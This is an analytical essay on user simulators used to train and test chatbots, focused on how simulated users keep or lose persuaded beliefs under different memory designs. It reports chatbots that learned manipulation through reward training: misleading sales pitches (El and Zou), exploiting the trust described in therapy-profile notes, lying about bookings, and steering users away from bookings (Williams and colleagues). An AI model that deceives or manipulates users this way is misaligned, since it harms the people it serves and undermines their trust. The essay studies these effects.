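In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a persona, read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one, without any conversation. Across two models, two training methods and five measures of harmful content, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Some increases started from a low level. In one case, misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The simulated customers never received the product, so none of them could find out that the pitch had misled them.

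Training for more ordinary tasks uses the same structure. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) starts each practice conversation from a statement of what the user wants and the user's opening message. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains customer-service systems for airlines and shops on a simulator that doesn't change during training. An experimenter testing whether a system can rebook a flight loses little by resetting the simulated passenger, because the passenger's later opinions don't affect the task.

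Some designs extend over several sessions. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) trains an assistant to take notes on a user's preferences for future sessions and rewards it for how completely and accurately they record those preferences. The assistant earns no reward for changing the user. *Mind2Dialogue* comes closer to what a study of lasting persuasion needs, since its simulated users carry their beliefs and values from one session to the next. *Momento* also simulates users whose inner states develop over time, but it uses them to test assistants that have already been trained.

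### The user forgets, but the chatbot keeps learning

At the end of an episode the simulated user loses everything the chatbot told her, but the chatbot keeps what it learned because training has changed its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its replies. Each new user in the experiment by Williams and colleagues therefore talked to a chatbot that thousands of earlier users had helped to shape. Its preference for users who liked red, for example, depended on learning that colour predicted ratings, which it could only do across many users, all of whom the program had since discarded.

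In such training, an experimenter can easily mistake a change in the chatbot for persuasion building up in the users. Suppose the average shift in a conversation grows from 4 points in the first round to 12 in the tenth. Every user in the tenth round is new and starts at 40, so the shift has grown only because the chatbot has changed.

An assistant may also keep notes about a particular user, and the designer has to decide separately when to erase them. *MemAudit* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, keeps the notes through all of one user's tasks and erases them before the next user. If a designer reset the simulated user after each session but kept the notes, the assistant would have a record of which arguments had worked on a user who had no memory of hearing them. It would rarely have that advantage over a real person.

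### What designers gain and lose

Resets make fair comparisons easy. Qian and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the system attempts the same task several times. In its basic form, GRPO scores attempt i by

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the attempt's reward, μ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Attempts with positive scores become more likely and those with negative scores less likely. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* uses groups of eight. The scores are fair only if all eight conversations begin with the same user. If the second began with a user whom the first had already moved from 40 to 52, the two rewards would differ partly because of the order.

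Researchers can compare training conditions in the same way. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) holds the training algorithm, reward and task fixed and varies only how much of the user's reply reaches the AI system, which makes any difference in the results easier to explain.

Resets also keep one conversation from affecting another, which makes the statistics simpler. A thousand of the users Claude wrote for Williams and colleagues may still be less varied than a thousand real people, because it wrote them in batches of 20, with 20 earlier examples in its prompt. Resetting also lets conversations run at the same time, whereas a user with a continuous history can't start a thirtieth session until the first 29 are finished.

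The skills a system learns this way can also work on people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by a model before training and one after. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). They chose immediately after reading, as the simulated customers had, so the study was a fair test of the skill that training rewarded, but it didn't test whether they would still have wanted the product a week later.

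Ratings given right after a conversation can miss regret that comes later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two shopping chatbots, the first trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the second on ratings given after the customers had seen a simulated outcome of their decision. Then 200 people tried the chatbots and, immediately afterwards, rated them almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

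An episode can also include some delayed consequences. In the better chatbot's training, the designer lets the simulation continue through the purchase and its outcome before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues recommend withholding the conversation from the model that predicts the outcome, so that the chatbot's exaggerations can't affect the prediction. This works well when there is a fact to discover, such as a television that lacks the promised resolution. But a person who has changed her mind about a policy may never encounter such a fact, and simulating an outcome doesn't estimate how fast her new opinion fades.

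Leaving out later consequences can make a chatbot look better or worse. A traveller who reached the airport without a ticket would probably stop trusting the booking chatbot, so users who remembered might teach it to be honest, or to deceive them in ways they wouldn't notice. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them.

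When a simulator resets at every episode, repeated conversations have no cumulative effect. Ten conversations that each add 12 points to the user's belief will all start at 40 and end at 52. The chatbot also cannot learn to accept a poor rating today for the sake of the user's trust next month, although such patience may matter a great deal in a test for manipulation.

### Starting with users who have already changed

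A designer can keep the resets and change what the program resets to. Suppose that earlier contact with chatbots has moved a population's average belief from 40 to 46, measured a month later. The designer can draw the starting users from this changed population, perhaps by basing their profiles on people in a follow-up study. The episodes remain short and independent, but the simulated users now reflect the effects of earlier contact with chatbots.

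In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot's instructions presented each therapy profile as notes it had compiled from previous interactions with the user. Some notes described a person who trusted the chatbot's advice even when it seemed questionable. Claude had invented the notes, and the interactions never took place. Still, the chatbot learned to exploit the trust the notes described.

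The main strength of the repair is that a developer can find out how a system treats people who have come to depend on it, without first simulating months of conversation. She can also make such people as rare or as common as she likes. Drawing whole profiles would be better than adding 6 points to everyone's rating, because people who stay persuaded may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much they trust chatbots.

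But the repair can't show whether the system would have made anyone dependent in the first place. Imagine that one chatbot moves its users by 12 points and another by 2. If both later meet users from the same stored population, those users start at 46 on average in either case. So do users whose earlier conversation was about cats and dogs. With both groups at 40 before and 46 after, the induced shift is

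D(t) = (46 − 40) − (46 − 40) = 0

Measured retention is still zero, because the designer added the extra 6 points and no conversation in the simulation influenced them.

Training has the same gap. KTO selects the best-rated conversations in each round. If a conversation makes its user more trusting and the designer responds by raising the trust of the whole starting population, every conversation in the next round benefits equally, and the one that caused the change gets no extra credit.

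A designer could restore part of the connection between episodes by building a separate population for each chatbot from its own conversations. Users of the more persuasive chatbot would then start with higher ratings, and the experimenter could compare the two systems over time. She would still have to specify how quickly the shifts fade, and she couldn't trace a later answer to a particular conversation.

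To measure a conversation's effect in the next episode, the program has to save each user after her conversation and start the next episode from the saved copy, alongside a copy of the same user who had the control conversation. *Why Bother Me Again?* already branches its test questions from saved checkpoints. The effect can then reach the next episode, but only because the user carries something over, which a reset by definition rules out.

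With an ordinary reset, the user who moved from 40 to 52 answers 40 when the experimenter asks her again after a month, because the program loads her original description.

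## Simulators that carry the conversation history

A simulated user can remember an earlier session if the program keeps the text of that session in the model's input. C_{t−1} in the user-simulator formula then covers all the user's past sessions as well as the current one. When the experimenter asks the user in the example about the policy again, the input includes the chatbot's arguments, her first rating of 40 and her later rating of 52, and the model predicts what such a person would now answer.

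In these simulators, an induced belief change lasts as long as the input contains text from which the model can infer the new rating. Time alone does not remove that text, but new text can push it out if the program limits how much history it passes to the model. The change's lifetime is therefore measured in tokens, and how many days it lasts depends on how much the user talks.

### Full history, sliding window and running summary

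The simplest program passes the whole conversation history to the model. This works until the history fills the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Each reply also takes more computation as the history grows, because the model processes all of it again.

A sliding window keeps only the most recent text and drops the oldest. A running summary replaces the old text with a short account of it, which a language model rewrites as the conversation goes on. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Before-Speak*, offer both as settings in a simulated town-hall meeting about compulsory solar panels. Their summary follows the rule

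M_k = S(M_{k−1}, a_k, u_k)

where M_k is the summary after the kth remark, S the model that writes it, u_k the remark and a_k the person who made it. The model never sees the earlier remarks again, only its previous summary of them. A third setting draws a few past rounds at random and favours recent ones. Round j has a weight of j^1.3, so after 100 rounds each draw is about 20 times as likely to pick the newest round as the tenth. This is already close to a memory store, which selects what to retrieve.

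For the sliding window, the lifetime of a belief change is easy to calculate. Suppose the window holds W = 128,000 tokens and each session adds s = 4,000. The window then holds

W / s = 128,000 / 4,000 = 32 sessions

If the chatbot persuades the user in session 1, the model can still read that conversation in session 32. In session 33 the program has to drop it, and the user's belief goes back to 40 because the model has only her starting description left to go on. These figures leave out the space needed for the user's description and the instructions. If those take up 8,000 tokens, only 30 sessions fit.

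The calculation does not depend on the date. A user with one session a day keeps the new belief for about a month, and a user with one session a month keeps it for two years and eight months. A user with ten sessions a day loses it during the fourth day. In each case, retention stays at 1 until the program drops the text, then falls to 0. If the program cuts the history message by message, the fall is spread over one session, which is still far more abrupt than a person's gradual forgetting.

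An experimenter who looks only at group averages could miss this. Suppose half the users have one session a day and the other half have three. After 20 days, the first group has had about 20 sessions and still answers 52, while the second has had about 60 and answers 40. The average is 46, so retention is 0.5, although no user has kept half of her shift.

The user can also renew the belief by talking about it. If she mentions in session 20 that she now supports the policy, that remark stays in the window until about session 52, long after the chatbot's arguments have dropped out. A user who repeats her opinion at least once every 30 sessions never loses it. Real people also seem to be influenced for longer by their own statements than by a chatbot's, judging by the chat logs of people with delusions, but their opinions don't depend entirely on having voiced them recently.

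With a running summary, the belief survives if each rewriting keeps it. Suppose the summary includes the sentence "she now rates the policy at 52" and every session's rewriting has a 97% chance of keeping it. After n sessions the expected retention is

R = 0.97^n

After 30 daily sessions this gives 0.40, which happens to match the share of GPT-4o's effect that remained in British participants after a month. But a user with one session a week would have only four rewritings in that month and would keep 89%. After 300 daily sessions almost nothing would be left, whereas people still had about 14% of the AI effect at a median of ten months. The rate is also hard to control, because it depends on what the summarizing model keeps. Instructing it to record the user's opinions could make the belief permanent, and instructing it to record only facts about a project could delete the belief after the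 first session. The model might also shorten the sentence to "she supports the policy", from which a later reader could infer a rating of 70.

### How well models remember what they can read

While a conversation is in the context window, a simulated user can usually repeat it far more accurately than a person could. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* by giving the same ten tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

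Four of the tasks were short tests of immediate memory: repeating digits, repeating them backwards, noticing when a letter matched one shown a few steps earlier, and recognizing words that had already appeared. In another, participants had to say where people lived after some of them had moved. In the other five, participants studied a factual passage, a story, a map or a set of crafting recipes, then had to answer questions or retell the story once the material had disappeared.

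People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all nine models repeated 20. On the factual passage, people answered 7.08 of ten questions correctly and the models answered nearly all of them. Most models scored near the maximum on most tasks, though the smallest Llama model was close to the human level at recognizing words.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the models forget. One prompt told the model to simulate a human participant in a psychology experiment. Another added that "humans have limited memory and therefore sometimes make mistakes". To compare the results with people's, they calculated

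humanlikeness = 1 − W₁

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which is roughly how far the models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have to move to match the human distribution. A value of 1 means the distributions are identical. On the digit task, every model began at 0.324.

The prompts mostly failed to make the models' memory more like people's. Asking the models to act as a human participant left their digit scores almost unchanged. The reminder about limited memory had no effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which still repeated 20 digits, but it lowered one Qwen model's score to 4.34, well below the human average. On the task about where people lived, both prompts made GPT-5.4 more accurate and so less like a person. The reminder brought many of the models closer to people only on the story-retelling task. Showing GPT-5.4 the full responses of five real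 participants helped if the responses came from the same task, but not if they came from a different memory task. A designer would therefore need examples of people forgetting the same kind of material that the simulated user is supposed to forget, which for persuasive conversations means follow-up data.

Limiting what the model could read worked better. Wang and colleagues built a program called the Compactor, based on the finding that people can hold about four chunks of information in mind at once. The model reads the material and writes notes into four labelled slots. When all four are full, it must overwrite or delete a note to add another. It then answers the questions using only these notes.

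With the Compactor, Llama 3.3 70B and one version of Qwen3-8B repeated 7 digits, and their humanlikeness rose by 0.61. On the factual passage, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 10 to 7.56, close to the human score of 7.08. The gains varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 still repeated 20 digits and answered every question on the passage, and GPT-5.4 repeated 19. These models evidently fit a lot into four slots, even though they were instructed not to pack a long run of items into one.

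A model can also get a higher humanlikeness score while imitating people poorly. Llama 3 8B could not repeat any sequence of digits with the Compactor, yet its score on that task rose by 0.353, because a span of 0 is closer to the human average than a span of 20.

The models' mistakes also differed from people's. When people got a digit wrong, they got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. Models with the reminder about limited memory did so 56.1% of the time, and tended to change one or two digits in the middle of an otherwise perfect sequence. Models with the Compactor did so 94.1% of the time, because they often kept the beginning of the sequence and lost everything after it. A simulated user with the Compactor could therefore remember a chatbot's first argument perfectly but completely forget its last.

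Wang and colleagues also compared the Compactor with an ordinary prose summary on two models. The Compactor's four slots produced more humanlike scores on average across the tasks. In a practical test, simulated readers predicted which of two biographies people would remember better. Llama 3 8B with the Compactor was right for about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, but the improvement was not consistent across models.

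This work doesn't show how to simulate forgetting over a month, because the participants did all ten tasks in one session of at most an hour and answered questions soon after studying the material. The Compactor also doesn't track time, so its four slots contain the same notes after a year as after a minute, unless new material replaces them. A designer could rerun it after every session, but forgetting would then again depend on the number of sessions.

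The tasks also measured recall rather than belief. In the experiments with fictional candidates, voters forgot most of the campaign material but kept the preference it had given them. If a designer limits recall to a human level and the model infers the belief from the arguments that remain, the simulated user may lose a new opinion that a real voter would have kept. Giving one of the four slots to the opinion would prevent that, but then the opinion would not fade at all.

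### How accumulated text moves a model's answers

The text in the context window determines what can influence a model's answer, but not how much, because a model can recall an argument perfectly without giving it any weight. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this influence in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models for their position on a question and had them debate it, listen to a persuader or read about related subjects. They then asked the same question again. The models answered as themselves, not as simulated users.

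After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had switched from one of two stated positions to the other in 54.7% of cases. On a scale from 0 to 100, it moved an average of 29.2 points from its first position. Grok 4's 27.2% shift in stated beliefs comes from a different experiment, in which models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions.

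| Model | Positions changed after debate | Positions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 18.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0% |

In the British experiments, conversations with an AI moved people by about 10 to 13 points, so GPT-5, which moved 29 points, seems too easy to persuade. The comparison is rough because the questions were different and Geng and colleagues measured the change between the first and second answers without a control conversation to subtract.

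An experiment by Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) illustrates how such a control can change the result a lot. They asked three small models for their position on a controversial topic, tried to persuade them of the opposite, asked again, inserted eight unrelated questions and answers, and asked a last time. When the persuader cited an authority, GPT-4.1 nano changed its position in 90% of trials and still held the new position at the end in 69% of all trials. Based on these numbers alone, about a quarter of the changes had faded.

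But without any persuasion, the same model changed its position in 80% of trials and kept the change in 52%. Subtracting these figures leaves an induced shift of 10 percentage points straight after the persuasion and 18 points at the end, so retention is about 1.75. An experimenter who left out the control would have reported that the induced shift faded, when it had, if anything, grown. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept a changed position more often without persuasion than with any of the five tactics. Models this unstable can't give a usable decay rate, though newer models may be steadier.

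Two later studies of related effects found that influence does not simply build up with length. *AMEL* (2026) had models judge items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgements that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no", and longer histories did not have a larger effect. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured how far assistants drifted from their usual manner during long coding sessions. They had already drifted by the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and the drift declined slightly afterwards. The amount of drift also depended heavily on the model. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most and GPT-6 hardly at all.

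Geng and colleagues found something similar for persuasion, where the models' stated beliefs changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, though the actions they chose kept changing for longer. With reading, the pattern depended on the material. Longer conservative texts produced larger shifts, while progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all. Together, these results suggest that a persuasive conversation has most of its effect on a simulated user quickly, and that the effect then stays fairly level while the text remains in context. But Geng and colleagues tested the models only straight after the debate or the reading, and they leave persistence and decay to future work.

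In an additional test, they removed up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question from the reading material, and the shifts did not consistently become smaller. The general slant of the remaining text was apparently enough to produce them. A program that tries to make a simulated user forget by deleting the chatbot's arguments from her history, but keeps the friendly conversation around them, may therefore leave part of the shift in place.

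These shifts may not be changes of belief. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of whether a statement is factual can change during a conversation, in a way that fits role-play. The changes were similar whether the model had taken part in the conversation or was given someone else's. The paper suggests that the shifts Geng and colleagues observed may also reflect the role a model is playing. This is no objection to using a user simulator, which plays a role by design. But role-play fits the idea that the changed answer depends on the text in the model's context and will disappear when that text is removed.

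### The pull of earlier answers

A carried history also contains the user's own statements, and models tend to stay consistent with opinions that the transcript attributes to them. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 copies of a model discuss in pairs how much funding a project should get. In one version, each copy saw only its current opinion, while in the other it also saw its opinions after its last two conversations.

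When 16 of the 18 copies of Llama 3 started out in favour of full funding for a neutral project, most moved towards a compromise. After 90 rounds, 28% still wanted full funding when they could see their past opinions, compared with 7% when they could not. Some replies cited the earlier opinion as a reason. In a multiple-choice version, the copies also agreed on partial funding less often when they could see their past choices. Results varied widely between runs, and the two models tested, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current simulators.

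The user in the example answered 40 before the conversation. If the model reads that answer while the chatbot is arguing, it may keep her later answers consistent with it, making the first shift smaller. She answered 52 afterwards, and consistency with that answer helps preserve the new belief in later sessions. Recording a rating after every message strengthens both effects. A model with the full history can look up the number she gave a month ago, which a person may have forgotten.

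Simulated people's opinions also drift towards the model's default view. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal et al., 2023), an early study, used GPT-3.5 to simulate groups of ten people who wrote and read tweets about claims such as global warming being a conspiracy. Each person started with an assigned opinion of the claim, from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive). Over 100 steps, the groups moved towards the scientifically accurate view. Even when all ten started convinced that global warming was a hoax, their average opinion of that claim ended at −1.3. Simulated people who talked to nobody and only restated their opinion repeatedly tended to move the same way.

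This drift can look like forgetting. Suppose the model itself favours the policy at about 60. Over many sessions, the persuaded user drifts from 52 to 58, and the control user, who never heard the arguments, drifts from 40 to 56. The induced shift is then

D(t) = (58 − 40) − (56 − 40) = 2

and retention is 2/12, or 0.17. That is close to the 14% measured in people, but nobody in the simulation has forgotten anything. The two users have both ended up near the model's opinion.

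Chuang and colleagues also compared two ways of carrying the history. With cumulative memory, the program added every tweet the person wrote or read to the prompt. With reflective memory, the model kept a summary and updated it with each new experience. The table gives the final average opinion and diversity (the standard deviation of the opinions) for groups without any instruction to favour evidence for their own view.

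| How the claim was worded | Memory | Average opinion | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | Cumulative | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False claim | Reflective | −1.37 | 0.75 |
| True claim | Cumulative | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True claim | Reflective | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The choice of memory hardly affected where the groups ended up. Diversity was somewhat higher with summaries, including in the four other comparisons, where the instructions did make people favour evidence for their own view. Four of the six differences could easily be due to chance, but the other two were about twice their standard errors. If summaries do preserve more diversity, this may be because they keep a person's own position but drop the details of what others wrote, though the experiment did not test this.

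In Yang and colleagues' town-hall meetings, simulated people whose memory consisted of summaries felt more strongly that opinion in the room was against them than they did with a window of recent rounds. Their sense of being contradicted also grew more slowly. Summaries apparently blur individual disagreements but make the overall mood easier to see. Since the summaries also depend on each person's profile, two simulated users could start the next session with different versions of the same persuasive conversation. Yang and colleagues did not measure how long anyone's opinion lasted.

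### What the user answers after a month

Suppose the user moved from 40 to 52 in a single session, never discusses the policy again, and answers according to the latest rating the model can find. The table compares a month without the chatbot with a month of two sessions a day on other subjects. The sliding window holds 32 sessions, and each rewrite of the summary has a 97% chance of keeping the rating. The model with the full history needs a window of about 244,000 tokens to hold all 61 sessions.

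| What the program carries | After a month without sessions | After a month with 60 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 52 | 52 |
| Sliding window | 52 | 40 |
| Running summary | 52 | 42 on average |

If she kept as much of the shift as the British participants did after talking to GPT-4o, she would answer about 45 after a month and about 42 after ten months.

A simulator that carries the full history always errs by making the belief change last too long, and the error grows as the real effect fades. Its estimate would be about right for beliefs that people keep, such as the moral judgements and self-ratings that showed no measurable loss after two weeks, but only because there was no forgetting to simulate.

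With a sliding window, the simulated user holds the changed belief too persistently while the conversation that changed it is in the window, and forgets it too readily once that conversation drops out. The chattier the user, the sooner this happens. If it happens between sessions 20 and 40, a test after 20 sessions would suggest that the chatbot's effect lasts, but one after 40 would suggest that it had faded.

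Whether a simulator with a running summary ends up above or below the human figure depends on the summarizing model. The table's average of 42 combines about one user in six who still answers 52 with the rest, who answer 40. If the belief change had a 99% chance of surviving each rewriting of the summary, the average would be 46.6, slightly above the human figure. With a 95% chance, it would be 40.6. The designer usually doesn't know this chance and would have to measure it by running many copies of the same user.

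All three variants answer 52 after a month without sessions, because no new text has arrived to make the program cut or summarize the history. Even if the designer adds the new date to the prompt, the prompt still contains the 52.

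## Simulators with a memory store that fades

With a memory store, the program retrieves a few past events for each reply. Each entry can have a date, so a designer can make old entries harder to retrieve or delete them after a while. Calendar time can therefore affect what the program retrieves, whereas it has no role when the program simply carries the conversation history. Many of these designs include a decay rate, but in the best-known one, that rate has little to do with how fast the simulated user's beliefs fade.

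### The memory cycle in Generative Agents

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) simulated a town of 25 people who cook breakfast, discuss a local election and organize a Valentine's Day party. A user simulator can use the same kind of memory, though none of these people is a chatbot user.

The program first writes each event a person perceives into a list called the memory stream. Each entry has a sentence, the time of the event and the time the program last retrieved the entry. The program also adds the person's starting description to the list, one phrase per entry. An opinion such as "John Lin thinks Sam Moore is a kind and nice man" therefore starts out as one memory among many.

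When the person is about to act or speak, the program gives every memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The general formula has a weight for each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program creates the memory. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Before adding the terms, the program rescales each one so that the lowest value among all memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

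The program then puts the top-scoring memories into the prompt, as many as fit, and the model writes what the person says or does. That becomes a new memory, and the cycle starts again.

The person also "reflects" whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day in the simulated town. The model reads the 100 latest entries and proposes three questions that can be answered from them. For each question, the program retrieves relevant memories and the model draws conclusions from them, such as that a student is dedicated to his research. The program stores these conclusions, called reflections, in the memory stream with pointers to the evidence, and later reflections can build on them.

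For the user who moved from 40 to 52, the stream would contain her original opinion, the chatbot's arguments and her new rating. After a reflection, it might also contain the sentence "she now favours the policy".

### Why the decay factor is not the half-life of the belief

The half-life of the recency term is easy to calculate:

ln 0.5 / ln 0.995 ≈ 138 hours

That is a little under six days. After 30 days, or 720 hours, the term has fallen to 0.995^720 = 0.027. If the belief faded at the same rate, 2.7% of the user's 12-point shift would be left and she would answer 40.3. The British participants who talked to GPT-4o kept far more of their shift after a month.

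But the recency term only affects which memories the program retrieves. The model reads the whole sentence of any retrieved memory, and a low score does not weaken the opinion in it. If the program retrieves the memory of a simulated user's new rating, the user can answer 52 after a month as easily as after an hour.

The rescaling weakens the effect of time further. If r is a memory's recency before rescaling, its value afterwards is

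(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest recency in the stream. During a month in which nothing happens, every r shrinks by the same factor, 0.027. That factor appears in both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out. Every memory therefore has exactly the same score as it did a month earlier, and silence causes no forgetting at all.

If the user has been busy since the persuasion, her newer memories score higher on recency, but by at most one point out of three. The table shows invented scores for three of her memories a month after the persuasion, when someone asks her about dinner or about the policy. The conversation about the policy is the oldest memory in the stream, so its recency score is 0.

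| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance to dinner | Total for dinner | Relevance to the policy | Total for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being persuaded, a month ago | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Looking up a recipe, yesterday | 0.88 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Reporting a broken boiler, just now | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The simulated user's memory of the persuasive conversation ranks last for retrieval when the subject is dinner, but first when it is the policy. Retrieval ranks memories against each other, so an old one can still come first whenever the topic matches. Many recent conversations about the same policy would outrank it, so she forgets because of competing memories on the subject.

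The number of memories that can be retrieved at once depends on the size of the context window. Park and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT whose window was too small for a simulated person's whole memory stream. If each memory takes up 40 tokens, a window of 128,000 tokens holds 3,200 memories, and a simulated user with fewer than that would never forget anything. Switching to a newer model could therefore make every belief permanent, even if the designer left the decay factor unchanged.

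Each retrieval also resets the recency term, because the program calculates it from the hours since it last retrieved the memory. If the policy comes up once a week, the term never falls below 0.43. An experimenter's question counts as a retrieval too, so a follow-up after one week makes the memory slightly easier to retrieve in the next follow-up, unless the experimenter questions a saved copy of the user instead.

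A reflection can still rank highly after the memories of the events behind it have faded. The program stores a reflection such as "She now favours the policy" as a new memory with its own date and importance rating, and that memory may match a question about the policy better than any of the chatbot's arguments do. If she reflects on it again a month later, the program stores another memory. The belief can therefore last indefinitely through newer copies, while the original conversation falls to the bottom of the ranking.

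### Forgetting rules in other systems

Other designs let the program delete memories, which makes forgetting more definite. *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes RecAgent, a simulator of people who choose films and discuss them with friends. Its "sensory memory" condenses each observation into a short sentence with a time and an importance score. The program then adds the sentence to short-term memory and compares it with the entries already there. Once enough similar observations have reinforced an entry, the program moves it to long-term memory, together with a more general insight.

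From long-term memory, the program deletes entries at random, with a probability proportional to

g = 1 − ((s + r) / 2) × max(r^β, δ)

Here s is the memory's importance and r its recency, both between 0 and 1. A β above 1 makes the risk g rise quickly at first, and δ sets a minimum that gives important old memories some protection. With s = 0.8, β = 2 and δ = 0.2, g is 0.10 for a brand-new memory, 0.84 when r has fallen to 0.5, and 0.92 when r is close to 0.

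This rule covers only long-term memory. The program reads all of short-term memory whenever the simulated user acts, so an argument still held there can influence her however old it is. Repetition also has a large effect, because a chatbot that makes the same point several times helps move it into long-term memory, along with an insight such as "the policy would save money".

RecAgent's memory can carry a changed opinion from one round of the simulation to the next. In one experiment, five simulated people watched a film and told their friends about it, and everyone scored it from 1 to 10 after each round. The scores ranged from about 3 to 8 at first and ended up clustered at 6 and 7. But the friends talked throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long an opinion would last after the influence stopped.

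Other rules are named after Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the nineteenth century measured how quickly he forgot lists of meaningless syllables. A common version gives each memory a strength of e^(−t/S), where t is the time since it was last recalled and S is a number that grows with every recall. *H-MEM* (Sun and Zeng, 2025) applies this kind of fading to an assistant's memory. When the assistant uses a memory, the program strengthens it if the user approves, weakens it if she objects, and otherwise lets it fade as usual.

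H-MEM also gives the model each memory's weight, as an indication of how far to trust that memory. In a user simulator, this could make a belief fade gradually, because the model would see the rating of 52 marked as faint. It's unclear whether the model would then answer 45, because Sun and Zeng tested how accurately an assistant answered questions about long dialogues, which doesn't require a model to turn weights into weaker opinions.

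In *GATSim*, Liu, Li and Ma (2025) simulated 70 people travelling around a city, using a memory adapted from Generative Agents. They recommend a daily decay factor of 0.90 for simulations that should emphasize recent patterns and 0.95 for those that should preserve habits for longer. The table compares the resulting recency terms with those of Generative Agents.

| Time since the last retrieval | GATSim, 0.90 a day | GATSim, 0.95 a day | Generative Agents, 0.995 an hour |
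|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 7 days | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 30 days | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Few memories in GATSim ever reach the last row, because the program also gives each one an expiry date. The lifespan depends on importance, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

lifespan = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × importance^p

For conversations, the minimum is 4 hours, the maximum is 2 days and p is 3.2. For reflections, the figures are 8 hours, 8 days and 1.6. A conversation of medium importance (0.5) therefore stays in memory for about 9 hours, and a reflection of the same importance for nearly 3 days.

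Each retrieval extends the memory's life by its original lifespan. To last 30 days, even a conversation of the highest importance must be retrieved at least 14 times, and a reflection three times. A simulated user with this memory forgets during a month without conversation, because memories reach their expiry date even if nothing else happens.

Reflections in GATSim sometimes have no basis in events. On the first day of one simulation, a traveller concluded that a road had been "consistently congested" during the morning commute, although she had never used it. A user simulator could invent a view about a policy in the same way.

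*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator called RecLoop to test whether recommendations become narrower over time. In each of 15 cycles, about 24,000 simulated shoppers each choose one of five recommended products. Each shopper has a written profile and a memory of the last five cycles, with no decay rate. Every five cycles, the model reads the shopper's entire history and rewrites the profile, using the original profile as an anchor.

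Once a persuasive event drops out of the five-cycle window, it can affect the shopper only through the profile. Because each reflection uses the full record rather than a running summary, a later one can restore a belief that an earlier one left out. The anchor, by contrast, may pull the shopper back towards her first opinions. The strength of this pull depends on how the model weighs the old profile against the history, since no numerical parameter sets it.

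### A model in which the opinion itself fades

In all of these systems, the decay applies to memories, and the model has to infer the opinion from whatever is left. A design without a language model can let the opinion decay directly. Nurek, Kołaczek and colleagues (2024), in *CODING*, describe a model of how opinions spread, called CoDiNG, in which each person has one number between 0 and 1 for the strength of opinion A and another for opinion B. When the person last encountered an opinion at time t₀, its strength at time t is

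w(t) = w(t₀) × f(t − t₀)

The function f is either exponential, e^(−λΔt), or a power law, max(1, Δt)^(−λ), where Δt is the elapsed time. Under the exponential, the opinion loses the same share of its strength in every unit of time, while under the power law it loses a larger share early on and smaller shares later. Hearing or voicing the opinion raises its strength from w to μ + (1 − μ)w, where μ sets the size of the boost. The person states an opinion only if its strength exceeds the other's by at least a threshold γ, and is otherwise "not sure".

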